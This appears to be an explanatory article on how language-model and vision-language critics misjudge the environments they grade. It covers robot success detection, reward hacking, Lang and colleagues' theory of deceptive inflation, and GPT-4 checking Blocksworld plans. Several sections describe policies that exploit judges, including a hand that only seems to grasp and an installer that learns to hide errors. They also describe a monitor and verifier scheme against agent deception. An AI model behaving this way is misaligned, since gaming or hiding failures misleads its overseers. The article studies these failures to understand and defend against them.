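# When language model critics misunderstand the environment they are judging

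## What a critic must know about the environment

A critic is a model that judges how an agent behaved and returns a verdict, a score or some other feedback. Increasingly, the critic is a large language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text. The agent may be a robot arm, a character in a game or a program that operates a computer. Its environment is the world it acts in, including the objects and rules of that world. A single robot experiment can produce thousands of attempts, too many for people to watch, so researchers have a VLM judge them. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that researchers then typically treat the VLM's answers as the truth.

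Suppose a robot is told to put the blue cup in the box, but it sets the cup on the table behind the box. The camera is in front, and the rim of the cup shows above the front wall of the box, just as it would if the cup were inside. The critic is given the video and answers that the robot did the job. It has the right task and a sensible standard for success, but it is wrong about where the cup is. If the robot is learning from those answers, it will learn to put cups behind boxes.

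### Learning from a critic

The state of the environment is the set of facts that hold at one moment, for example that the cup is on the table, the gripper is open, and the box is empty. The dynamics are the rules by which an action changes the state. *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (Li and Zhong, 2025) writes the dynamics as a function $T(s, a, s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If the gripper opens while it holds a cup over a box, the cup will almost certainly be in the box in the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

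In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy and makes many attempts at a task. It receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. The goal is to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards weighted less by the discount factor $\gamma$. Only $R$ specifies the task in this procedure. If $R$ is high when cups are behind boxes, the algorithm will tend to produce a policy that puts them there.

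In a simulator, a short program can read the true coordinates of the cup and the box and compute a ground-truth reward from them. In a real kitchen, those coordinates aren't recorded, so the critic works under partial observability. It sees some of the facts through the camera and has to infer the rest. A reward model (a model trained to turn observations of behaviour into a numerical reward) also has to infer the facts it can't observe.

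### The forms of feedback

Critics return five main kinds of thing.

- A yes/no verdict. Navasardyan and colleagues list its uses: as a reward, as a filter on training data, as a way to rank policies, and as a trigger for the robot to try again.
- A score, say from 1 to 5, or a progress value for each moment of the video. A score can reward partial progress, so the agent gets some signal before its first success.
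- A preference between two behaviours. Researchers often train a reward model on many such comparisons. A preference can also steer a robot while it acts: in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), a VLM chose between candidate futures that a video model had generated, which raised average success by 11% on real tasks and 5.9% in simulation.
- A written comment, such as "the cup is beside the box, lift it over the edge". A language model agent can read it before the next attempt. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that a single number carries far less information than a comment. The comment still has to be right, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names its quality as the key factor in performance.
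- Reward code. The language model writes a program that computes the reward, and the simulator runs that program during training. The model need not see the agent at all, so a mistake about the environment can be in the program before the first attempt begins.

Li and Zhong also count advice as feedback: which action to take, which state to aim for, how to correct a movement.

### Four mistakes about the environment

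The critic in the cup example misperceived the scene, as VLMs often do when the deciding detail is small. Navasardyan and colleagues asked 13 VLMs to judge whether each of 2,197 recorded robot attempts had succeeded. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, so a coin toss gets 0.5.) The critics did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts make contact, none got above 0.60. The researchers also read one strong model's reasoning and found that it tended to favor "success" when the evidence was unclear.

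Replacing the picture with text doesn't remove the problem. Li and Zhong drew a small grid in keyboard characters. The agent was an arrow pointing right, toward an unlocked door. One critic described the agent as facing down, concluded that a step forward would hit a wall, and preferred a left turn.

A critic can also interpret each step correctly but lose track of the state from one step to the next. If the robot puts the cup in the box at step 6 and empties the box at step 15, a critic judging step 20 has to account for both events. A model can fail at this even when it knows the rules. In Li and Zhong's tests with a simulated robot arm, models correctly stated how a movement changes the gripper's position but then calculated the wrong position.

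A critic can also have wrong rules about what actions do, and then even flawless reasoning leads to a bad verdict. Li and Zhong saw this most often in HierarchyCraft, a text game about gathering materials and crafting tools. One model planned to make a furnace because it had planks and sticks, but the game's recipe requires eight cobblestones.

If there are two blue cups on the table, or two boxes, the critic may check the wrong one against the instruction even when it sees everything, remembers everything and has the physics right. A wrong-object failure is an execution that performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that training a robot policy on a learned reward model made such failures more common, along with real successes.

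All of these mistakes can lead to the same "yes", so the verdict alone doesn't show which one the critic made. The critic's written reasoning sometimes does. Another way to find out is to supply one missing piece of information at a time, such as a closer picture or the rule book, and see whether the verdict changes. When Li and Zhong did this with the rules, full descriptions of the dynamics generally made feedback more accurate, but they made the smallest model's feedback less accurate in HierarchyCraft, where the descriptions are long.

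### Wrong facts and wrong goals

In none of these cases was there anything wrong with the critic's standard of success. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a neat way to write this down. They have human evaluators in mind, but the algebra fits a model just as well. Let $\xi$ be everything that happened in an attempt, and let $\omega$ range over the features an evaluator cares about, such as "the cup is in the box". Write $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ for the extent to which a feature is really present and $R_\omega$ for its value. The attempt is then worth

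$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega .$$

The evaluator doesn't have $\xi$, only an observation $o$, and forms a belief $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ about each feature. The feedback is therefore

$$G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega .$$

The cup example has one feature, "cup in the box", worth 1, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$. The critic gives a reward of 1 to an attempt worth 0, even though its values are exactly those its designers intended. A critic with a wrong goal would have $\epsilon$ right and $R$ wrong. It would recognize that the cup is behind the box and still reward the attempt, perhaps because the table looks tidy.

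The distinction matters because the repairs are different. A second camera corrects $\epsilon$ and does nothing for $R$. Lang and Forré propose a further repair for wrong facts: if one knows what the evaluator believed, one can credit the feedback to the believed behaviour. Praise for the misplaced cup then teaches that a cup in the box is good, which is true. (Their own example is a simulated robot hand that people thought had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it.)

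*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers in language model training, makes the same distinction between errors in the verdict and errors in the specification. It concludes that a better judge fixes only errors in the verdict. In one case, a model was trained on a list of medical criteria under a strong judge. The strong judge's errors did not grow during training, whereas a weak judge's had, but judges working without the list still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. Specifications also go wrong in robotics, even when the check reads the true state. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or the check contradicted.

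It can be hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it has wrong facts or wrong goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which people explained an agent's route without knowing what it liked or whether its beliefs were accurate. False beliefs and preferences both did well as explanations. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy (2018) argues that people's apparent blunders may be close to optimal under the rules they believe the environment follows, so it helps to estimate those rules before guessing at their aims.

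A language model's inaccurate beliefs are easiest to separate from its inappropriate preferences in a world small enough to know completely. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses grid worlds for this reason, with 3,194 decisions by one model. It examines whether the bad decisions are better explained by inaccurate beliefs about the state or by inappropriate preferences, or whether the model had both right and failed to act on them. Some cases stay ambiguous even in a grid. In a task used by Li and Zhong, only the number of steps to the goal counted, but a strong model marked down optimal moves because they went too near a cliff. Li and Zhong classify this as missing domain knowledge, but it could equally be described as a preference for safety that wasn't part of the task.

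### False positives and false negatives

A critic gives a false positive when it accepts or rewards a failure as a success, and a false negative when it rejects a success or leaves it unrewarded. *RoboReward* (2026) has an example of each from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. In one video, a robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it, and the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, a robot pulled a drawer open as asked, and the model gave it 2. In training, the first score can reinforce the wrong behaviour, and the second weakens the signal for the right behaviour.

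Here are 100 invented attempts at the cup task, from a robot early in its training.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the box | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Cup not in the box | 8 (false positives) | 72 | 80 |

The critic rejects 2 of the 20 successful attempts and accepts 8 of the 80 failed ones, so its false-negative and false-positive rates are both 10%, and it is right 90 times in 100. But failures are so common at this stage that they make up 8 of the 26 attempts it accepts, nearly a third. Perceived success, meaning success according to the critic, is 26%, while true success is 20%.

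### Why a fixed error rate understates the harm

Whether a 10% error rate is tolerable depends on how the errors fall. Suppose they strike at random. Gupta and Joshi write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate, $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate and $r^*$ for the true outcome, 1 or 0. The average reward is then

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^* ,$$

which for the table comes to 0.1 for a failure and 0.9 for a success. Success still pays far better, so training moves in the right direction, only more slowly. (With a limited training budget it may also end at a lower level.)

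Suppose instead that all eight false positives are cups behind the box, and that the critic accepts every cup behind the box. The policy then receives a reward of 1.0 each time it puts a cup there, against an average of 0.9 for a cup that is really inside. Placing the cup behind the box is also easier, since the robot needn't lift it over the edge. After some training, 100 attempts might contain 30 cups in the box, 60 behind it and 10 other failures. The critic accepts 27 of the real successes and all 60 of the cups behind the box, so perceived success is 87%, while true success is 30%. The critic hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate has gone from 10% to 86% because most of the policy's failures are now the kind that the critic accepts.

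Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. An algorithm that makes highly rewarded actions more frequent can produce it without any intention to cheat. In a well-known example, retold in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its cameras. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they proved that, across all possible randomized policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. A useful critic will almost never meet that standard. A more realistic goal is a substitute that correlates with the true reward on ordinary behaviour,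 but *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that training on the substitute can break this correlation.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, using answer checkers with deliberately planted faults, and tracked how the checkers' error rates changed during training. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every answer earned the reward and learning stalled. A second checker accepted only the half of that range on one side of the correct answer. It made fewer errors at the start but trained worse models. A third accepted anything that contained the word "python". The models learned to write what looked like code, with an arbitrary number as its output, and their accuracy fell to almost zero.

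False negatives did less damage than false positives. One checker rejected every answer in English, but one of the models switched to Chinese and kept improving, though with a delay. A policy can learn to avoid unfair rejections, but it has no incentive to stop doing something that is unfairly rewarded.

These were arithmetic problems with deliberate faults, and a robot may never find its critic's weakness. Gupta and Joshi read the wider literature as showing that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. A robot that never leaves a cup behind the box can't learn that the critic rewards doing so. Partial observability makes such discoveries more likely, because the critic can misjudge whatever it can't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied human evaluators who see only part of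 the environment. They proved conditions under which training on the evaluators' feedback is guaranteed to yield policies that inflate their apparent performance, make extra effort to impress the evaluators, or both.

The accuracy a critic needs depends on its job. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) accept an average error rate when the critic filters recordings or ranks finished policies, provided false positives and false negatives are reported separately. In those uses, nobody selected the candidates to fool the critic. When the critic supplies a training reward, they also require that the policy be unable to find a region of wrong scores by searching. A test on a fixed set of videos can't establish that, so they want researchers to label attempts from both the beginning and end of training and report the critic's error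 on each.

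## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball

The cup behind the box is an invented case, but something very similar has happened with human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about joint work with DeepMind, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was grasping it. Lang and Forré use this simulated hand and ball as their example, in which the people judging the videos sometimes credited the hand with a grasp.

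### How choices become a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognize but can't easily express as a reward function, such as a backflip. They showed an evaluator two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The evaluator could also call a tie or decline to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

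A reward model then has to explain those choices. It gives a number $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ to each moment of a clip, based on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. The further the total for clip $\sigma^1$ is above the total for clip $\sigma^2$, the more likely the evaluator should be to choose $\sigma^1$:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)} .$$

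A lead of two points gives a probability of 88%, and equal totals give 50%. Chess ratings similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize $\hat r$, and clips of the new behaviour go back to the evaluators.

This takes little feedback. With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of one person's time. But in the Atari game Qbert, the agent didn't learn to beat the first level after 5,500 human comparisons. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.

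When evaluators compare a hand hovering in front of the ball with an arm waving about far from it, they choose the hovering hand because it looks like progress. Hovering looks the same to them as a real grasp, so when they compare those two, they call a tie or pick either one. The reward model fits those answers best by giving the hovering and grasping clips the same total reward. Grasping then brings the learning algorithm no more reward than hovering, which is presumably easier to learn because the hand never has to hold anything.

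Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 88% above to 84%. This accounts for random mistakes, but not for a camera angle that fools evaluators every time. In that case, collecting more comparisons only reinforces the mistake.

### Why the picture hid the gap

A camera maps a point at sideways position $X$, height $Y$ and distance $Z$ to the image position $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$, where $f$ depends on the lens. All points on a straight line from the lens therefore land on the same spot. If the hand moves along such a line, away from the ball and towards the camera, it stays in front of the ball in the image and only looks larger. At 90 cm from the camera it looks about 11% larger than at a metre, which is easy to miss in a two-second clip with no reference for size.

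OpenAI's repair was to draw thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The evaluators' goal and the learning algorithm stayed as they were, but two states that had looked alike now looked different. OpenAI reports that this addressed "this particular problem", without figures, and somebody had to notice the problem first. (Robot policies trained on a model's judgement have exploited camera views too.)

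Earlier frames can also help if they show how the hand got where it is. The 2017 reward model scored each moment from the current observation and action or, in Atari, from the last four frames. Christiano and colleagues noted that where observations are partial, the reward could depend on the whole sequence. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) argues for this approach because a reward model with no memory cannot distinguish between different histories that lead to the same observation. But memory does not correct wrong labels. If the evaluators praised the hovering hand, even a reward model with a perfect view of the scene would learn to score it highly.

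### Scoring the return one believes in

Lang and colleagues built a theory around this kind of failure. Their agent sees the full state, and the judge sees only part of it. As before, let $\xi$ be everything that happened in an attempt and $G(\xi)$ its true worth. The judge receives an observation $O(\xi)$, such as a video, and considers what could lie behind it. Write $B(\xi' \mid o)$ for the probability that the judge gives to attempt $\xi'$ after seeing $o$. The judge's score is the expected return under that belief:

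$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid O(\xi))\, G(\xi') .$$

The true $G$ is on the right-hand side, so this judge has the correct values and can be wrong only about the facts. The belief can be any probability distribution, sensible or not. Lang and colleagues assume that the judge chooses between two attempts according to the 2017 formula, with believed returns in place of true ones.

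Given enough comparisons, an algorithm that assumes the judge is fully informed will then learn $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. It will favour the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over the policy's attempts, when it should favour the one with the highest $J$, the average of $G$.

Let $\bar E^+$ be the average amount by which the judge overrates a policy's attempts, and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which the judge underrates them. Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

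- Deceptive inflation: $\bar E^+$ is higher and so is $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy looks better, and the judge overrates it more.
- Overjustification: $\bar E^-$ is lower, but so is $J$. The judge underrates the policy less, and real performance is worse.

Their illustration of overjustification is a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work. The advisor ends up well informed, but there's no time left to plan what comes next.

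The main result is that when training on $J_{\text{obs}}$ selects a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. This assumes that the same state always produces the same observation.

The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^- .$$

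The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overrating or less underrating. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this as an inequality in which the evaluation error must favour the selected policy by at least as much as that policy's true return falls short of the best one's.

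"Deceptive" implies nothing about intentions here. The hovering hand qualifies because evaluators overrate it and because it scores well as a result.

### An installation log

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The judge reads only the log. The agent earns 1 point for the driver and another 10 for a working CUDA installation, but loses 5 if the CUDA installation fails. It can also suppress error messages, but it loses 6 points for a failure hidden this way, because the judge dislikes hidden failures.

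If the log ends after the driver and doesn't mention CUDA, either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or CUDA failed and the agent hid it, for a return of −5. Suppose the judge assigns the two cases equal probability and scores the log at −2. An open failure gets −4. Failing silently therefore scores two points higher than failing openly, although its actual return is one point lower.

If the installation works half the time, the averages are:

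| After the driver, the agent | True return | Return the judge believes in |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, and the judge overrates that policy by 1.5 points on average, which is called deceptive inflation. Training would select the policy that shows errors only if the judge were more than five-sixths sure that a log with no error messages means a hidden failure.

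So should the judge just be more suspicious? Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and that the judge is 90% sure that silence hides a failure:

| After the driver, the agent | True return | Return the judge believes in |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA, errors shown | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA, errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The best policy is now to stop, but stopping looks terrible, so training selects the open installation instead. This is an example of overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding anything.

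With these rewards, if the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy. A hidden attempt either leaves the same log as stopping or visibly succeeds, so on average it always looks better than stopping. Lang and colleagues also trained policies on this task with simulated judges and a 50% chance of success. As they varied the judge's suspicion and the penalty for hiding, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

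### Correcting for what the judge believed

The repair mentioned earlier, crediting praise to the behaviour the judge believed had occurred, puts $B$ into the learning procedure, which then looks for a return function whose believed values match the judge's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this, with the judge's beliefs known exactly, on the two cases above and two from a similar task. The corrected version picked the right policy in three of the four cases, whereas ordinary training had picked a wrong one in all of them.

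It failed in the case with even odds, where the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback determines only a weighted average of the values of those two successes. A return function that assigns an enormous value to success with suppressed errors, and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success, fits the feedback perfectly, and a policy trained on it will suppress errors. The feedback leaves the same ambiguity in the 10% case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck.

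They call what remains the ambiguity. It consists of every return function $G'$ that rewards on states could produce and for which

$$\sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o)\, G'(\xi') = 0 \quad \text{for every observation } o .$$

Adding such a $G'$ to the true return changes none of the judge's choices, so no amount of feedback can rule it out. If only $G' = 0$ qualifies, the choices determine the true return up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

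People don't hold probabilities over whole sequences of states, so Lang and Forré work with features instead. A code reviewer illustrates their condition for recovering the true return. Suppose the reviewer values valid code at 1 and a security hole at −3 (the numbers are invented). A valid program with a hole that the reviewer misses gets a score of 1. If the reviewer misses every hole, the scores contain no information about how bad holes are, and a learning system could conclude that they are good. But if the reviewer spots the hole in another valid program and gives it a score of −2, subtracting the value of valid code gives −3 for the hole. A system that knows what the reviewer overlooked can then correct the first program's score from 1 to −2, even though the reviewer still thinks that program is fine.

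In general, recovery is possible if the true features of every attempt are a weighted sum of the features that the judge believes in across the available observations:

$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o) .$$

The same weights $Z_{\xi o}$ then turn the judge's scores into the true return. The judge may misread many observations, but it must sometimes notice each bad feature that can occur.

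Background knowledge can make up for missing observations. Lang and Forré show this in a two-by-two grid inspired by the 2017 robot. A hand earns a reward for pressing while it is on a button, and the judge looks at the grid from below, so a hand in the button's column may or may not be on the button. The learning system can recover the reward if it assumes that only presses affect the reward and that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change it. Some views allow only one arrangement of hand and button, apart from rotations and reflections. The feedback on these views gives the value of a press in that arrangement, and the system can subtract this value from the feedback on more ambiguous views. Without the assumption about rotations and reflections, the system could not detect a reward of 1 for one arrangement and −1 for its mirror image, because the two would cancel out in the feedback.

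All of this requires a model of the judge's beliefs. Li and colleagues, who restated the main theorem, object that specifying belief states by hand doesn't work for open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large AI model as the features instead of specifying them by hand. They suggest imitating the judge's beliefs by showing the model only what the judge saw, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They consider this the shakiest part of their proposal and didn't test it.

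### When the judge is a model

The theorem about inflation and overjustification applies almost unchanged to a critic. Its proof requires a score for each attempt and a policy that maximizes the average score, but the judge need not be human or even have beliefs. If a VLM gives different verdicts on the same video, its average verdict can serve as $G_{\text{obs}}$.

The theory assumes that the judge's beliefs stay fixed while the policy changes, which arguably fits a model better than a person. A person who has caught a few hovering hands may start to doubt the next one, but a VLM with fixed weights and a fixed prompt interprets the thousandth video the same way as the first. Fixed beliefs matter because knowledge of the policy can cancel the error. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the policy behaves.

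Other assumptions are less safe. In the installation example, the judge considers only explanations that fit the log. But a model can reach conclusions that its observation rules out, as when the critic read a right-pointing arrow as facing down. White lines in the scene help only if the judge reads them correctly. Lang and Forré's version can handle such errors, since their judge may see everything and still get a feature wrong, but it requires each feature to have one fixed value. If a model's standards change with the wording of the prompt, there is no single set of values to recover.

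Correcting perfectly for a judge's factual errors still recovers only the judge's own values. Training is meant to capture those values when the judge is human, but a model's values are only a stand-in for human ones. The critic that marked down optimal moves near a cliff might keep doing so even after every factual error had been corrected for.

A model's beliefs are easier to measure than a person's because researchers can stage thousands of scenes in a simulator, ask the model what each one shows, and compare its answers with the true state. But the policy may later produce a scene that the researchers didn't test.

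Li and colleagues instead give the overseer more to see. In their set-up, a monitor reads the full record of what an agent did and either accuses it of deception or clears it. A language model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier upholds an accusation. An ideal verifier would score a correct accusation at $+c$, a correct all-clear at 0 and anything else at $-c$. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour survives an imperfect verifier if the verifier's average score is less than $c/2$ from the ideal and the penalties outweigh the gains from deception. The $c/2$ limit must hold for every possible record and claim, so the guarantee fails if the verifier reliably misreads even one kind of attempt. In tests with small language models on a simulated shopping site, the method beat the strongest alternative by 39.8% in tasks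 completed without deception. The monitor can read a complete text record of what a shopping agent did, but a video of a robot hand may not show whether the fingers touched the ball.

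## Checking plans in a world of blocks

Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle in which a hand that can hold one block at a time must rearrange a few blocks on a table into particular stacks. A critic judging a plan reads a complete description of the starting position, the goal and the rules, so it can't be misled by a camera angle. If its verdict is wrong, it most likely lost track of the blocks partway through the plan.

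The hand has four actions. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear and on the table, hand is empty | hand holds X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty |
| Put down X | hand holds X | X is clear and on the table, hand is empty | hand holds X |
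| Stack X on Y | hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | hand holds X, Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |

As Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) set out in *ACPBench Hard*, each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, facts it adds, $\text{add}(a)$, and facts it deletes, $\text{del}(a)$. The action is possible in state $s$ if $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it then leads to the state

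$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a) .$$

A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state contains all the goal facts. A program called VAL checks this by simulating the plan symbolically, testing the preconditions at each step and the goal at the end, as *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes. VAL is a sound verifier, meaning it accepts a plan only if the plan is correct under the rules. When a plan fails, VAL reports the first impossible action and the missing precondition, for example that the hand can't pick up the red block at step 7 because the red block isn't clear.

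### One block that isn't clear

Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Here is a plan with six steps.

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | hand holds C; A and B are clear |
| 2 | Put down C | all three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3 | Pick up A | hand holds A; B and C are clear |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A is on B; A and C are clear |
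| 5 | Pick up B | impossible, because A is on B |
| 6 | Stack B on C | not reached |

VAL stops at step 5. The plan has the right actions and would work if steps 5 and 6 came before steps 3 and 4.

A critic needs to make only one mistake to approve this plan. B is clear until step 4, when A is placed on it. If the critic fails to delete the fact that B is clear, steps 5 and 6 both appear possible. The critic's final state then contains "A is on B" and "B is on C", as the goal requires.

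### GPT-4 approves its own plans

In 2023, many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them. This hope rested partly on an idea from complexity theory, that checking a solution often takes less computation than finding one. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) doubted that this idea applies to language models, which in their view do something closer to approximate retrieval.

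GPT-4 acted as both planner and critic on 100 random Blocksworld problems. One prompt asked it for a plan. A separate prompt gave it the plan and the rules in plain words, and asked whether the plan was valid and, if not, why. The planner received the criticism and tried again until the critic approved the plan or 15 rounds had passed. The plan validator VAL then checked the final plans.

| | GPT-4 accepts | GPT-4 rejects | Total |
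|---|---|---|---|
| Valid plan | 54 | 1 | 55 |
| Invalid plan | 38 | 7 | 45 |

GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 plans correctly. It approved 92, including 38 that would have failed. GPT-4 solved 40 problems without a critic, 55 with itself as critic, and 88 with VAL. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the extra attempts may explain part of the rise from 40 to 55.

The false-positive rate here is 84%, but this overstates how often GPT-4 would accept a given bad plan. The loop ends at the first approval, so the table includes every bad plan the critic approves but omits those it rejects in early rounds.

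### Good plans rejected

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, also tested GPT-4 as a critic on plans that no loop had selected. For each of 100 problems, it judged five plans: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that was possible but missed the goal, a random one and one that GPT-4 had written. It accepted 64 of the 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones (15%).

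They then repeated the test in Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same puzzle with misleading names. "Attack" replaces "pick up", "succumb" replaces "put down", "overcome" replaces "stack" and "feast" replaces "unstack". The facts are renamed too. In the rules that *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) prints, one can attack an object only if Province, Planet and Harmony are true, and the attack makes Pain true. The renaming does not affect VAL, which treats names as labels, but GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans. It still judged 79.6% of all the plans correctly because most were invalid, and a critic that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%.

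Stechly and colleagues also ran the full loop with several kinds of critic. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| | No critic | GPT-4 as critic | VAL says yes or no | VAL names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, checked by VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

In the last column, the planner gets no feedback and answers the same prompt repeatedly until VAL accepts a plan. Because this worked about as well as feedback in most of their tests, Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains come mainly from having many guesses and a sound verifier. The Blocksworld row doesn't fit that conclusion very well, since feedback that named the first error raised success from 60% to 87%. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference, 74% against 86%, on 50 problems.

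### How the two errors fit together

One critic accepted almost everything and the other rejected almost everything, though both were GPT-4 and the underlying rules were identical. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 was judging how sensible a plan sounded. It rejected all 100 random plans in ordinary Blocksworld, but it accepted 30 of the 100 plans with one impossible action. It accepted 53 of its own 55 valid plans, yet only 78 of the 100 correct plans that came from elsewhere, and it also accepted 17 of its own 45 invalid plans. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the plans are lists of attacks and feasts, hardly any plan sounds sensible. (The breakdown by type comes to 49 false positives in ordinary Blocksworld, not 64, so it may come from a different prompt or run.)

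GPT-4's explanations also suggest that it wasn't tracking the state of the blocks. It correctly rejected 70 of the plans with an impossible action, but it correctly identified both the action and the missing precondition for only 8. It never did so for plans of this type that it had written itself. In one comment, it wrote that the plan puts the blue block on the red block, then objected that the blue block was on the yellow one.

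The loop makes the false positives worse. If a critic accepts each bad plan with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of $n$ bad plans is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n .$$

At the 19% approval rate from the fixed plans, a planner that can't solve the problem has a more than 95% chance of getting at least one bad plan approved in 15 attempts. This resembles reward hacking, although no training takes place and the planner's behavior never changes.

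A policy in training can learn to avoid a critic's false negatives, but the planning loop keeps only the latest plan. When the critic rejects a good plan, the planner replaces it with another. In Mystery Blocksworld, the planner lost its few good plans this way.

### Writing out the state

GPT-4 still misjudged plans when asked to think step by step before giving its verdict. When Stechly and colleagues tried this in ordinary Blocksworld, the false-positive rate fell from 19% to 8%, but the false-negative rate rose from 15% to 24%. The loop solved 53 problems, two fewer than before.

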